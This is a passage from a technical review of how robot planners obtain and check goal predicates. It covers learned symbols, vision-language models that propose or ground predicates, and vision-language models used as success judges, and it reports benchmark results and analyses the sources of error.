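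The guarantee of sufficiency covers the robot's existing skills, but not necessarily the goals a person might have. For skills that always end in the same set of states, Konidaris and colleagues point out that the method "severely restricts" the possible goals, because a feasible goal must contain some skill's entire effect set. If the robot's skill can leave an apple anywhere in the bowl, the robot can't make a plan that is certain to put it on the left side. If no skill treats decaffeinated coffee differently from ordinary coffee, the method produces no symbol that distinguishes them, even if the difference matters to a patient. *Learning Portable Representations* adds that the symbols are tied to the task in which the agent learned them.

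### Codes that flip

A system can also invent symbols from pictures alone, without any skills. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced LatPlan, a program that does this for puzzles. A 2021 paper of the same title by Asai, Kajino and colleagues describes a fuller version.

LatPlan trains on unlabelled pairs of images showing a puzzle before and after a legal move. One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a string of zeros and ones, and a second, the decoder, learns to rebuild the image from that string. Each position in the string becomes a proposition. One sliding-tile puzzle example has 200 propositions, named z0 to z199. Further networks learn how moves change the string, and LatPlan converts what they learn into STRIPS actions. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a formula such as z3 ∧ ¬z7 ∧ … ∧ z199.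 An ordinary planner then finds the moves, and the decoder turns each step back into a picture.

McDermott renamed a program's symbols to show how little they contained. LatPlan's symbols never had names, but they do need to be stable. Slight noise in the pixels, for example, may cause the encoder to give two images of the same state different codes. Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem and propose countermeasures.

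Suppose that a photograph is encoded as 200 positions, and that each position has a 1% chance of flipping between two photographs of the same scene, independently of the others. The two codes then match only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the time. Even with a 0.1% chance, they match only 82% of the time. LatPlan accepts only goals that specify a single complete state, so an agent that tested such a goal against a new photograph would fail to recognize that it had succeeded whenever even one position flipped. Flips can also make the planner treat one arrangement of the tiles as several different states and fail to find a route between them.

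The networks can also make the opposite error and give different states the same code. Training penalises them for the total difference in pixels between the original image and the rebuilt one, so leaving out a detail that covers few pixels, such as whether a cupboard is latched, adds little to the penalty. The latched and unlatched cupboards could therefore end up with the same code, and an agent whose goal depended on the latch would then report false successes.

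*STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a newer system that also takes its goal from a picture. It assigns its training images to states in a graph, gives each state one set of predicate values, and trains a classifier to predict those values from the image. Two views of the same state therefore have the same target values, which should discourage predictions from flipping between views, as long as the system has assigned both views to that state.

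### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

Vision-language models (VLMs) can invent predicates with English names. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the model writes each predicate as a short Python program. The program for Holding, for instance, returns "false" if the robot's fingers are open. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and asks a VLM whether the robot is holding the block. Other programs compute predicates from existing ones. For example, a block counts as being on a plate if it rests on another block that is on the plate.

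The robot explores by trying plans, and the model proposes new predicates based on examples of skills that worked and skills that failed. A search then keeps a small set that predicts when each skill will work. In one run, the robot began with 800 failed plans for making coffee. After eight rounds it had no failures and had kept 9 of 46 candidate predicates. Across five simulated domains, the method solved nearly all the test tasks, about as many as hand-designed predicates did.

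Some of the proposed predicates were sensible, but the VLM couldn't detect them reliably. In a task where some blocks were too heavy to lift, the model proposed IsWood and IsMetal, but the VLM struggled to tell which blocks were which. Liang and colleagues changed the blocks to black and white, which didn't help, and then to red and green, which did. The VLM also couldn't judge IsJugFilled well enough, so they supplied that predicate themselves. The success rates therefore come from tasks adjusted to what the VLM could detect.

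A predicate's code can also fail to match its name. EmptyGripper, which the system invented for stacking blocks, checks only whether the fingers are fully open, so a gripper that has closed on nothing counts as full. Anyone who reads the five lines of code can find the error, though.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns predicates from a few demonstrations instead of exploration. A vision-language model (VLM) proposes predicates from the images, often more than 100, including synonyms and opposites such as "cooked", "grilled" and "uncooked". The VLM labels each predicate in every image, and a search keeps the few that make planning work best on the demonstrations. Inconsistent labels produce poor plans, so the search tends to discard predicates that the VLM can't label consistently. It doesn't discard a predicate that the VLM consistently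 mislabels if those labels are still useful for planning.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a Spot robot with two tasks, each in five variants with three starting states. They compared it with a VLM that received the same demonstrations and wrote the plan directly:

| | Clearing and wiping a table | Making juice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented predicates and a planner | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
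| VLM writes the plan | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

These figures count correct plans, not finished tasks, so they don't measure whether the robot would stop at the right time. Athalye and colleagues traced every failure on the real robot to the VLM misjudging a predicate.

In these tests, the invented predicates served mainly as preconditions. People supplied the goal predicates, which makes the goals readable but not necessarily accurate. In a simulated kitchen, KettleBoiling is true when the kettle is on a burner and the knob for that burner is on, so even an empty kettle counts as boiling as soon as it reaches a burner that is on. The predicate the system invented for the same kitchen is true when a surface's z value, normally its height, is above 1.59. Turning the knob makes it true, and it must be true before the robot pushes the kettle into place. It apparently stands for "the burner is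 on", though that is hard to tell from the formula.

In the juice task, the vision-language model couldn't tell whether a cup was under the right valve, whatever the predicate was called. Athalye and colleagues marked the two regions on the table by hand, and the system then invented a predicate called InsideWasteValveRegion. If someone moved the juicer, a cup inside the old mark could still satisfy the predicate while the waste ran onto the table.

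Both systems also tell the VLM which action has just taken place. In an example prompt, Liang and colleagues tell it that the robot has "successfully executed" a pick, and Athalye and colleagues ask it for the expected changes before the visible ones. This helps when the arm hides the object, but it also lets the expected effect count as evidence that the effect occurred, much as in Migimatsu and Bohg's labels. Liang and colleagues assume that the robot can tell whether a skill has succeeded. If it can't, the prompt gives the VLM false information.

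More recent systems keep the English names and extend what they cover. *ExoPredicator* (2025) proposes predicates in a similar way but simplifies the perception problem, so its results are weak evidence about detectors. In *TANDEM* (2026), a VLM invents predicates for steps that a person will carry out by remote control. Each predicate has a plain-language definition, such as "x is open", which a VLM later checks against the image. The reader and the detector therefore use the same words, though the VLM may apply them differently than the reader would.

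*PDDL-ART* (2026) deals with goals that look the same as the starting state. In an oil change, the cap is fastened both before and after the work, so a goal that mentions only the fastened cap is true before the robot starts. The system has to invent a predicate such as IsOpenedOnce(cap). A single image of a fastened cap can't show whether this predicate is true, so the program has to store whether the cap has been opened. If it records the cap as opened because it issued the unscrew command, the predicate is ungrounded.

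### Reading an invented goal

Suppose an operator wants to check that a robot's goal is to have the apple in the bowl. What the operator would find depends on where the predicates came from:

| Source of the predicate | What the goal might look like | What the operator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained for a named predicate | in(apple, bowl) | Its error rate for this predicate, from independent labels |
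| The robot's skills | σ17 | Examples of states that pass and fail the test |
| LatPlan | z3 ∧ ¬z7 ∧ … ∧ z199 | The picture that the decoder produces, and other scenes with the same code |
| A vision-language model | in(apple, bowl) | The code or the question behind the name, and the model's answers on awkward scenes |

Unnamed symbols have the advantage of being grounded from the start. A symbol built from a skill begins as a test on sensor data, so it can be mislabeled only once someone names it. The robot can also check some of these symbols without human help. If the test indicates that a skill can start and the skill then fails to start, the test was wrong. LatPlan's codes have no such check on whether they capture what matters for a task, because they are trained largely to reconstruct the input image.

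Learning predicates from data answers Harnad's complaint that a planner's symbols connect only to other symbols. It doesn't ensure that the robot pursues what a person wants, because the person still has to choose a symbol or supply a picture of the goal. Suppose an operator watches a robot, notices that the learned predicate σ17 becomes true whenever an apple lands in the bowl, and labels it in(apple, bowl). If the test for σ17 actually accepts any state in which the gripper is open above the bowl, the label is wrong. The operator could not discover this from successful runs and would have to watch some in which the apple missed.

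This argument gives less support to predicates proposed by a vision-language model. Each predicate is named before it has a detector, so the detector can fail to match the name from the start.

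## Vision-language models that supply a planner's facts

Learning or inventing predicates requires data from the robot's own tasks. A VLM can answer "Is the apple in the bowl?" without any such data, so several research teams write the predicates themselves and use the model only to check whether they hold.

### One question per fact

*S3E*, by Azran, Goshen and colleagues, describes a program that first translates each predicate into a question and then has a VLM answer every question from the camera image. In one example, a robot works at a table with four objects on it, divided into a blue section and a white section. The state consists of 13 facts: eight about which section each object is in, four about whether the robot is holding each object, and one about whether the gripper is empty. When the robot picks up a spray bottle from the blue section, three of the 13 answers change.

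The S3E team reports a precision of over 90% in simulated and physical robot experiments, without naming the model. It also distinguishes the model's uncertainty about what the scene contains from uncertainty about what the predicate means. The second kind arises when the people who wrote the predicate may never have settled how it applies to a case, such as a mug standing across the line between the sections. Better vision can't remove this uncertainty, but the team reduces it by adding instructions to the questions and arranging the scene to avoid ambiguous cases.

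A planner needs more than one accurate snapshot, because the state changes with every action. Merler and colleagues use a longer procedure in ViPlan, their benchmark for planning from images:

1. **List the facts.** The program turns each possible fact into a question with a template, so that holding(bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the VLM answers yes or no.
2. **Plan.** The answers form the initial state, and a classical planner called Fast Downward finds a plan.
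3. **Check the preconditions.** Before each action, the VLM answers questions about that action's preconditions.
4. **Check the effects.** After the action, it answers questions about the expected effects.
5. **Start again if necessary.** If any answer differs from what the planner expects, the program asks about all the facts again and makes a new plan.

A VLM used in this way is called a grounder. The main alternative is a direct planner, a VLM that takes the image as input and chooses the actions itself.

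### ViPlan's two domains

Merler and colleagues compared grounders with direct planners on 75 tasks in each of two simulated domains. In Blocksworld, coloured blocks stand in columns, the whole scene is visible, and the only action moves the top block of one column to another. In the household domain, a robot sorts books, packs food or closes up a house, and its camera shows only part of the scene. The simulator gave both methods the correct facts about anything out of view.

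The researchers screened 21 open models and kept the five best: InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma-3 27B. They tested each method in four variants, so every overall figure below covers 1,500 attempts.

| | Simple | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grounder | 67% | 47% | 24% | 46% |
| Blocksworld, direct planner | 22% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
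| Household, grounder | 11% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Household, direct planner | 58% | 27% | 18% | 34% |

Blocksworld results varied widely between models. As a basic grounder, InternVL3.5 38B solved 83% of the tasks and Gemma-3 27B solved 7%. Larger commercial models showed the same contrast between the domains. GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the Blocksworld tasks as a grounder and 13% as a direct planner, but it solved 5% of the household tasks as a grounder and 55% as a direct planner. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered did not consistently improve results.

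Merler and colleagues used an oracle, a planner that receives the full, correct state from the simulator, to confirm that the household tasks are solvable. The grounder used the same actions and received correct facts about everything out of view. Wrong answers about what the camera could see therefore caused it to lose nearly all its success.

*See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) made a similar comparison in Atari games, a shooting game and a simulated home. All three VLMs did better when they received accurate symbols along with the picture. When the models had to extract the symbols themselves, the benefit depended on the model's ability and the complexity of the scene.

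### Wrong answers in the household

The five models answered between 46% and 80% of the household questions correctly, depending on the model and the difficulty. They did fairly well on the predicates `holding` and `inside`, but even the strongest models scored below 90% on `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`.

Some of the failures are due to how the predicates are defined. The name "reachable" suggests distance, but ViPlan's planner uses the predicate to record where the robot last drove. In its action model, driving to an object makes that object reachable and other objects unreachable. If the robot drives to a bowl with a cup beside it, reachable(cup) becomes false in the planner's state, even though the cup looks within reach in the picture. If the VLM labels the cup reachable, its output contradicts that state, and the program has to start again.

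A wrong answer can make the planner rule out an action it needs or attempt one that is impossible. In one Blocksworld run, an orange block was on top of its column, but the VLM answered that it wasn't. The planner needed to move that block and gave up when it found no other way to reach the goal. In a household run, the goal was to have two windows open. The VLM answered that an open window was closed, so the planner tried to open it. The simulator refused the action, and errors like this can repeat until the episode ends. This error was also a missed success, since half the goal was already true.

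Wrongly accepting a precondition would probably do more harm outside the benchmark. ViPlan's simulator blocks an illegal action, leaves the scene unchanged and reports the failure to the program. A physical robot might push against the open window. Merler and colleagues based this account on failed runs they inspected by hand, so it explains how episodes fail but does not estimate how often each error occurs or how often a robot stops with its goal unmet.

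### How small errors add up

An episode can require up to 120 correct answers. If each answer is right with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that all n are right is aⁿ:

| Accuracy per answer | 10 answers | 40 answers | 120 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | Practically 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

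A detector that is 99% accurate would get through fewer than a third of the longest episodes without a mistake. At household accuracies of 80% or less, most attempts would fail within ten questions, so the length of the episode hardly matters.

The measured results don't follow this formula closely. On the hard Blocksworld tasks, InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, InternVL3.5 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B all answered 98% of the questions correctly, but they solved 15, 14, 2 and 1 of the 25 tasks, respectively.

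One reason is that some answers matter more than others. Strong models almost always answer correctly whether one column is to the left or right of another, but no action depends on this, so these questions raise a model's average accuracy without helping it plan. Every move depends on the predicate *clear*, which indicates whether a block is on top of its column, and *clear* was the hardest predicate for the models.

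Replanning also changes the figure. The agent can recover from a mistake if the program detects a contradiction and the next image leads to a better answer. In a version of Blocksworld where 10% of actions failed at random, InternVL3.5 38B did as well as before. But the models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make their output deterministic, so a model that answers a question wrongly should give the same wrong answer when asked again about the same image. Merler and colleagues tried adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt, with a warning that one of them might be wrong, but this made little difference. Each replan also requires dozens of new questions, including 30 for the predicate "on" alone when there are six blocks.

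Correlation between errors can help as well as hurt. Suppose that a model is always right in half of all scenes and 98% accurate in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, and it answers 120 questions without a mistake in 54% of episodes, compared with 30% if errors were equally likely in every scene. But if its kitchen were one of the difficult scenes, the model would do badly however often it tried.

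Some errors are detectable because a VLM's answers contradict each other, for example by placing an apple both on the table and in the robot's hand. Azran and Keren automatically extract rules against such combinations from the description of the planning problem. Their program then plans for several likely states at once, as RoVLaP by Azran and colleagues does. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, planning from the single most likely state succeeded in 16.7% of Blocksworld problems and 70.7% of problems about moving groceries. Planning from a set of states raised these rates to 32.6% and 80.0%. With the true state, the planner solved 95.0% of the grocery problems, so perception errors still lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points.

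In Blocksworld, the improvement needed both parts of the method. It disappeared when Azran and Keren used weaker rules, and the full rules barely helped when they used a simpler way of choosing the states. Rules of this kind can't catch an error that produces a possible state, such as identifying an open window as closed.

### Planning with a blank image

The direct planners' 34% in the household might suggest that VLMs see well enough when nobody makes them answer in predicates. To test this, Merler and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one and left the text unchanged. They used InternVL3.5 38B:

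| | Normal image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grounder | 83% | 0% |
| Blocksworld, direct planner | 16% | 4% |
| Household, grounder | 4% | 0% |
| Household, direct planner | 24% | 24% |

The direct planner solved just as many household tasks without any images. Its text input included the goal, the available actions, the facts about objects out of view, and a list of which earlier actions had failed. From these, a model that knows how people usually put away books can often guess the next step. A grounder has to get the state of the room right before it can begin, but a direct planner can succeed without knowing it, so the comparison between 34% and 5% doesn't measure which method reads images better.

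The test covered only one model. The averages were equal, but with a blank image the direct planner's successes rose from 11 to 16 of 25 simple tasks and fell from 5 to 0 on the hard ones, so the picture may have mattered when plans were long.

### DKPROMPT's opposite result

An earlier study, *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024), found that grounding works better in a household. It tested five simulated tasks, such as boiling water in a microwave and storing firewood. Its program also asks the VLM about preconditions before each action and effects afterwards, but the VLM may answer "skip" if it is unsure, and the program then keeps the value it already has. With GPT-4, the program completed 66.5% of attempts on average, compared with 53.0% when it checked only effects and about 41% when it checked only preconditions. A direct planner did worst of all the methods. Gemini 1.5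 and Claude 3 did worse than GPT-4.

Merler and colleagues object that the comparison was unequal. DKPROMPT could replan whenever something went wrong, while the direct planner had to follow the plan it made at the start. ViPlan lets both methods replan after every action. They also point out that the five tasks were private and that all the models were commercial.

This explains why DKPROMPT beat the direct planner, but not why it succeeded so much more often than ViPlan's grounders. Its perceptual task was easier. The simulator supplied the initial state, so the VLM only had to answer questions about the next action or the last one. The program was also given the correct answers for whether the hand was empty, what it held and whether an object was hot. It never asked the VLM about reachable or nextto, two of the hardest predicates for ViPlan's models.

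Four other predicates had no detector. Zhang and colleagues classified turnedon, filled, inroom and insource as imperceptible, and their program assumes they are always true. But the simulator deliberately includes failures in which a switch stays off or a cup isn't completely filled. The program can't detect either failure directly, because turnedon and filled are ungrounded. A robot with the goal filled(cup) would judge it achieved no matter how little water the cup contained.

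The study does show a benefit from asking precise questions. DKPROMPT did better than a version that asked only whether the action was possible and whether it had succeeded. An action's listed effects specify what should have changed, which its name alone doesn't.

### Writing out the whole state

Asking about every possible fact becomes slow as the number of objects grows. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) instead has the VLM write out the true facts. The VLM first lists the objects and their types, then fills in predicates from a restricted set, in which each position accepts only listed objects of the right type. It can't introduce a new object halfway through or write that a table is on a colour, but it can still choose the wrong block.

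They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small on how accurately they extracted objects, predicates and goals. For planning, they used Flash Lite, a cheap model, and also ran ViPlan's two methods with it:

| All with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Blocksworld: simple, medium, hard | Household: simple, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| SYMBOLIZER | 100%, 100%, 76% | 92%, 88%, 40% |
| ViPlan's grounder | 80%, 20%, 0% | 44%, 48%, 0% |
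| ViPlan's direct planner | 96%, 92%, 44% | 8%, 0%, 0% |

With this model, the grounder did worse than the direct planner in Blocksworld but better in the household. This reverses ViPlan's original pattern, so the contrast between the domains depends on the model as well as the task. The direct planner's household score was lower than that of any of the five open models, so a problem with its output format or the setup may have contributed. The grounder still averaged 31% in the household, far above GPT-5.2's 5% with the same method.

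SYMBOLIZER's own household results provide little evidence about vision, because it received the initial state and goal of each task as written descriptions. The model translated this text into predicates, a simulator computed the effects of each action, and a search program handled the planning. The Blocksworld results did start from images, and they show that a cheap 2026 model can interpret a clear scene of coloured blocks well enough for planning.

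Azirar and colleagues scored each list of predicates by F1, where a perfect score is 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on photographs of real blocks but 0.85 in a cluttered simulated kitchen, where the objects are small and hard to tell apart. Flash Lite scored 0.70 in the kitchen. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 are the newest models in any of these studies, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

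### Turning an instruction into a goal

People usually state their goals in words, and something has to translate them into goal predicates. If the translation is wrong, even perfect detectors will only show whether the robot has achieved the wrong goal.

Azirar and colleagues call this translation the current bottleneck of their system. Their results support that more clearly for weak models than for strong ones. Mistral Small scored lower on goals than on predicates in seven of ten problem sets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only two. The hardest set was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks between pegs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.71 on its goals, Flash Lite 0.59 and Mistral Small 0.20. An instruction such as "Move all disks to the rightmost peg" doesn't give the disks' final order, and the models had to translate it without seeing the picture. Some of the apparent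 errors come from the benchmark, which is inconsistent about including the predicate "clear" in its goals.

A high score can also hide a serious mistake. One instruction in their tests asks for a tower with yellow over pink, green, red, purple and blue, in that order. The correct goal needs five predicates:

on(yellow, pink) ∧ on(pink, green) ∧ on(green, red) ∧ on(red, purple) ∧ on(purple, blue).

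If the model leaves out the last predicate, F1 is still 0.89. The planner finds a plan, the robot builds a tower of five blocks with the blue one beside it, and the goal test passes because every condition in the model's goal holds. If the model instead reverses the last predicate to on(blue, purple), the goal requires two blocks to be directly on top of the purple one. No plan can achieve that in Blocksworld, so the planner exposes the error.

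Some systems use such failures to correct the translation. ViLaIn, an earlier program that writes planning problems from pictures and instructions, tries again when the planner can't solve one. Azirar and colleagues ran it with Flash Lite and found that retries sometimes made the goals worse. On photographs of real blocks, two retries lowered the F1 for goals from 1.00 to 0.80. They explain that retries are made without another look at the scene and favour problems the planner can solve over accurate ones. But on one version of the Tower of Hanoi, where first attempts were poor, retries raised the score from 0.41 to 0.66.

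A program translates the goal only once per task, so Azirar and colleagues suggest using a larger model for that step. A person can also compare the four remaining predicates with the instruction before the robot moves and see that the blue block is missing from the goal.

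## Vision-language models that judge whether a task succeeded

A VLM can also make the final goal test by itself, judging from the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt whether the robot carried out the instruction. Nobody has to translate the instruction into predicates, so a translation can't leave out part of it. But there is also no formula for a person to read, and a single answer determines whether the task counts as done. Robotics researchers already use these judgments to rank controllers, to filter recordings, and as training rewards, though using them as rewards creates further problems.

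### Thirteen judges, fourteen sources

Most tests of models that judge robot tasks take all their recordings from one project. *FailBench* combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Failures make up 54% of the attempts. Three quarters of these failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests staged failures or made them by editing successful runs. The labels come from the people who collected the recordings. The *FailBench* team checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label.

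They tested 13 judges, of which these are a selection. The scores are balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Kind of model | All sources | Staged mistakes | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Trained on robot failures | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
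| RoboReward-8B | Trained on robot failures | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Trained on robot failures | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 judges, misjudged roughly one attempt in four. In the source of the staged mistakes, a person controlled the arm and sometimes deliberately fumbled a grasp or misplaced an object. The assembly recordings show a person using a robot arm to fit parts onto a standard test board. No judge scored above 0.60 on the assembly recordings, and the average was 0.52.

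Training a model specifically to detect robot failures didn't help it judge unfamiliar recordings. All five such models scored below every general model except the smallest, and none beat its own base model, although two came within 0.003. Guardian, which helped a robot arm recover from disturbances when it checked each step, averaged 0.80 on the two sources from its own developers' benchmarks, compared with 0.57 for its base model. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.60 and the base model scored 0.64.

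RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 81%, but 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, and the model classifies almost every attempt as a failure. On a balanced sample from the same source, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

### Why contact is hard to see

Moving an apple from a table to a bowl changes a large part of the image, but a peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully inserted. In a shot of the whole workspace, the difference may occupy a few dozen pixels, and the gripper often hides the point of contact.

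The FailBench researchers based this explanation on reading some of the errors, without sorting every attempt by type. Assembly is also difficult for other reasons, such as the knowledge of the board it may require. A controlled experiment in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the explanation more directly. A simulated arm held a cube over a tray without letting go, which counts as a failure, and Qwen3.8-27B judged the final image from a low camera in front of the tray. When the bottom of the cube was above the tray's rim, so that the gap under the cube was visible, the model accepted none of 160 attempts. When the arm held the cube a little lower, so that the rim hid the gap, the model accepted 148 of 160.

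A model can also report the decisive fact and still accept the attempt. Guan and colleagues asked their judges separately about visual evidence, such as whether the gripper was holding the cube. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reporting a grasp had no clear connection with rejecting the attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much more likely to reject a tray attempt when they reported a grasp.

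More camera views help only if the model reconciles them. In one FailBench attempt, a gripper never closed on some grapes. The grapes appeared to be between its jaws in one view, but two other views showed them still lying on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success".

Cropping the images recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the FailBench team's method, a model looks at four frames and the instruction, then draws a box around the region that should show whether the task succeeded. The judge sees only that region, except in views from moving cameras, which are not cropped. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most in a simulated data source where the decisive object is small and the scene is wide, raising balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.80. On assembly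 tasks, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

The gain seems to come from removing distractions. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped region lost much of the improvement. Neither cropping nor masking can reveal a contact that the camera didn't capture. Force or sound recordings might have revealed it, and four of the sources included them, but the judges received only images and the instruction.

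### When the evidence is ambiguous

FailBench examines some of the reasoning that Gemma generated before its verdicts and reports that it often identified the uncertain point but still ended in a verdict of "success". In one failed attempt, the reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was in a drawer "or just at the drawer" and never resolved it. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty for the rest of the recording, but the reasoning stated that the apple was clearly visible inside. Gemma also accepted attempts in which a bowl was upside down the whole time. The five-centimetre rule makes the same mistake because it measures only distance.

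Longer reasoning didn't prevent these errors. Gemma wrote 1,868 characters on average before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one, perhaps because the difficult cases needed more discussion. The examples come from an informal reading of a small share of the errors, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

Not every model errs in this direction. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on attempts in which a robot competently performs the wrong task, such as turning a pink cube to the right when told to turn it left. The movement itself doesn't look like a failure, so the judge has to compare it with the instruction. The examples came from successful demonstrations. Half kept their original instruction, and the rest received a different one of the same type, such as an instruction to lift the blue block for a recording of a robot lifting the red one.

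The following counts, worked out from the reported rates, are for simulated recordings from one camera:

| Judge | Accepted, instruction matches | Accepted, instruction doesn't match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 106 | 6 of 97 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98 of 106 | 57 of 97 | 68% |
| I-FailSense | 100 of 106 | 13 of 97 | 91% |

Qwen2.5-VL accepted more than half of the mismatched attempts, while GPT-4o rejected three quarters of the correct ones. A designer who knows only that a judge is 60% or 70% accurate can't tell whether the robot will stop too early or keep repeating finished work.

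I-FailSense is a small vision-language model that Grislain and colleagues trained on pairs like these. They added classifiers that use its internal layers as input, and combined their votes with the model's own answer. Its results outside its original simulator are less impressive. On real robots it reached 74% after further training on real recordings, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL without that training. In a different simulator it detected 89% of the failures, most of them errors in controlling the arm, such as an incomplete grasp or a wrong rotation. But that test contained no successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. The version trained only in simulation scored 0.50 on FailBench, the same as guessing.

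### One familiar arm, then unfamiliar ones

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge with 27 billion parameters on about 52,600 recordings. It takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success. On 268 new runs of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in its training data, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. On 459 recordings from laboratories and robots not in its robot training data, the main reported result is an AUROC of 0.890.

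AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The measure depends only on how the judge ranks attempts, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off for accepting one. Suppose a judge gives every success a probability of 0.9 and every failure 0.6. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it accepts everything, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Comparing 95.2% with 0.890 therefore doesn't reveal how much worse RoboJev does on unfamiliar robots. Chen reports both measures for both tests, which makes a proper comparison possible:

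| Judge | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen | AUROC, SO-101 | AUROC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.993 | 0.890 |
| Its starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.989 | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.978 | 0.861 |

RoboJev's balanced accuracy drops by 17 points when the laboratory and robot are new. Training improved its score by seven points on the familiar arm but not elsewhere, a pattern similar to Guardian's. The GPT and Claude models saw only four frames, so they might score higher with the same input as RoboJev. Chen also inspected the test sets during development, which could have inflated RoboJev's scores.

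RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unfamiliar recordings, where the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of successes was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 on the SO-101. An engineer who chose a stopping threshold θ on one robot would have to check it again on another robot.

Chen's SO-101 runs come from ArmnetBench, which FailBench also draws on. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on FailBench's sample of these runs, far below GPT-6 Astra's 93.3% in Chen's test. Astra is a newer model, but the samples also differ. Chen used runs from seven controllers, while FailBench kept only those from the most successful one, whose failures may be harder to spot.

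Some outcomes aren't visible. Chen had one person label 200 public recordings, 65 of which that person marked as unclear, so RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% on this set covers only the other 135. *RUIBench* also left out six tasks whose outcomes are hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra, judging from the final images, confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's.

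### What a "success" verdict is worth

Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, but few robots produce them in equal numbers. Take a judge that accepts 85% of successes and 31% of failures. Its balanced accuracy is (0.85 + 0.69)/2 = 0.77, the same as the best result on FailBench. Over 1,000 attempts, it would produce these verdicts:

| Attempts that succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of "success" verdicts that are right |
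|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 765 | 31 | 96% |
| 500 | 425 | 155 | 73% |
| 200 | 170 | 248 | 41% |

The less often a robot succeeds, the less trustworthy the same judge's "success" verdicts are. If only a fifth of attempts succeed, a judge that accepts 85% of successes can accept only about 1% of failures if 95% of its "success" verdicts are to be right.

The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as the robot improves, but Guan and colleagues found that these rates changed when they trained a simple controller to put the cube in the tray. They used only successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge's verdicts did not affect the training. Training raised the controller's success rate from 67% to 97%. Attempts in which the judge accepted a cube that was still in the gripper fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of the total. But among the attempts that ended with the cube still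 in the gripper, the judge accepted 50%, up from 31%, because the arm now more often held the cube below the rim.

More than half of that rise also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller to all of its attempts, good and bad, so the size of the rise depends partly on how this particular controller learns. The robot still produced far fewer false successes overall, but an engineer who tested the judge on the early attempts would have overestimated how well it would catch the later failures.

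### Judging work on a computer

Computer-using agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, and vision-language models often judge from screenshots whether the agents have finished. These models can wrongly report success when, for example, an edit appears on the screen but the agent never saved it.

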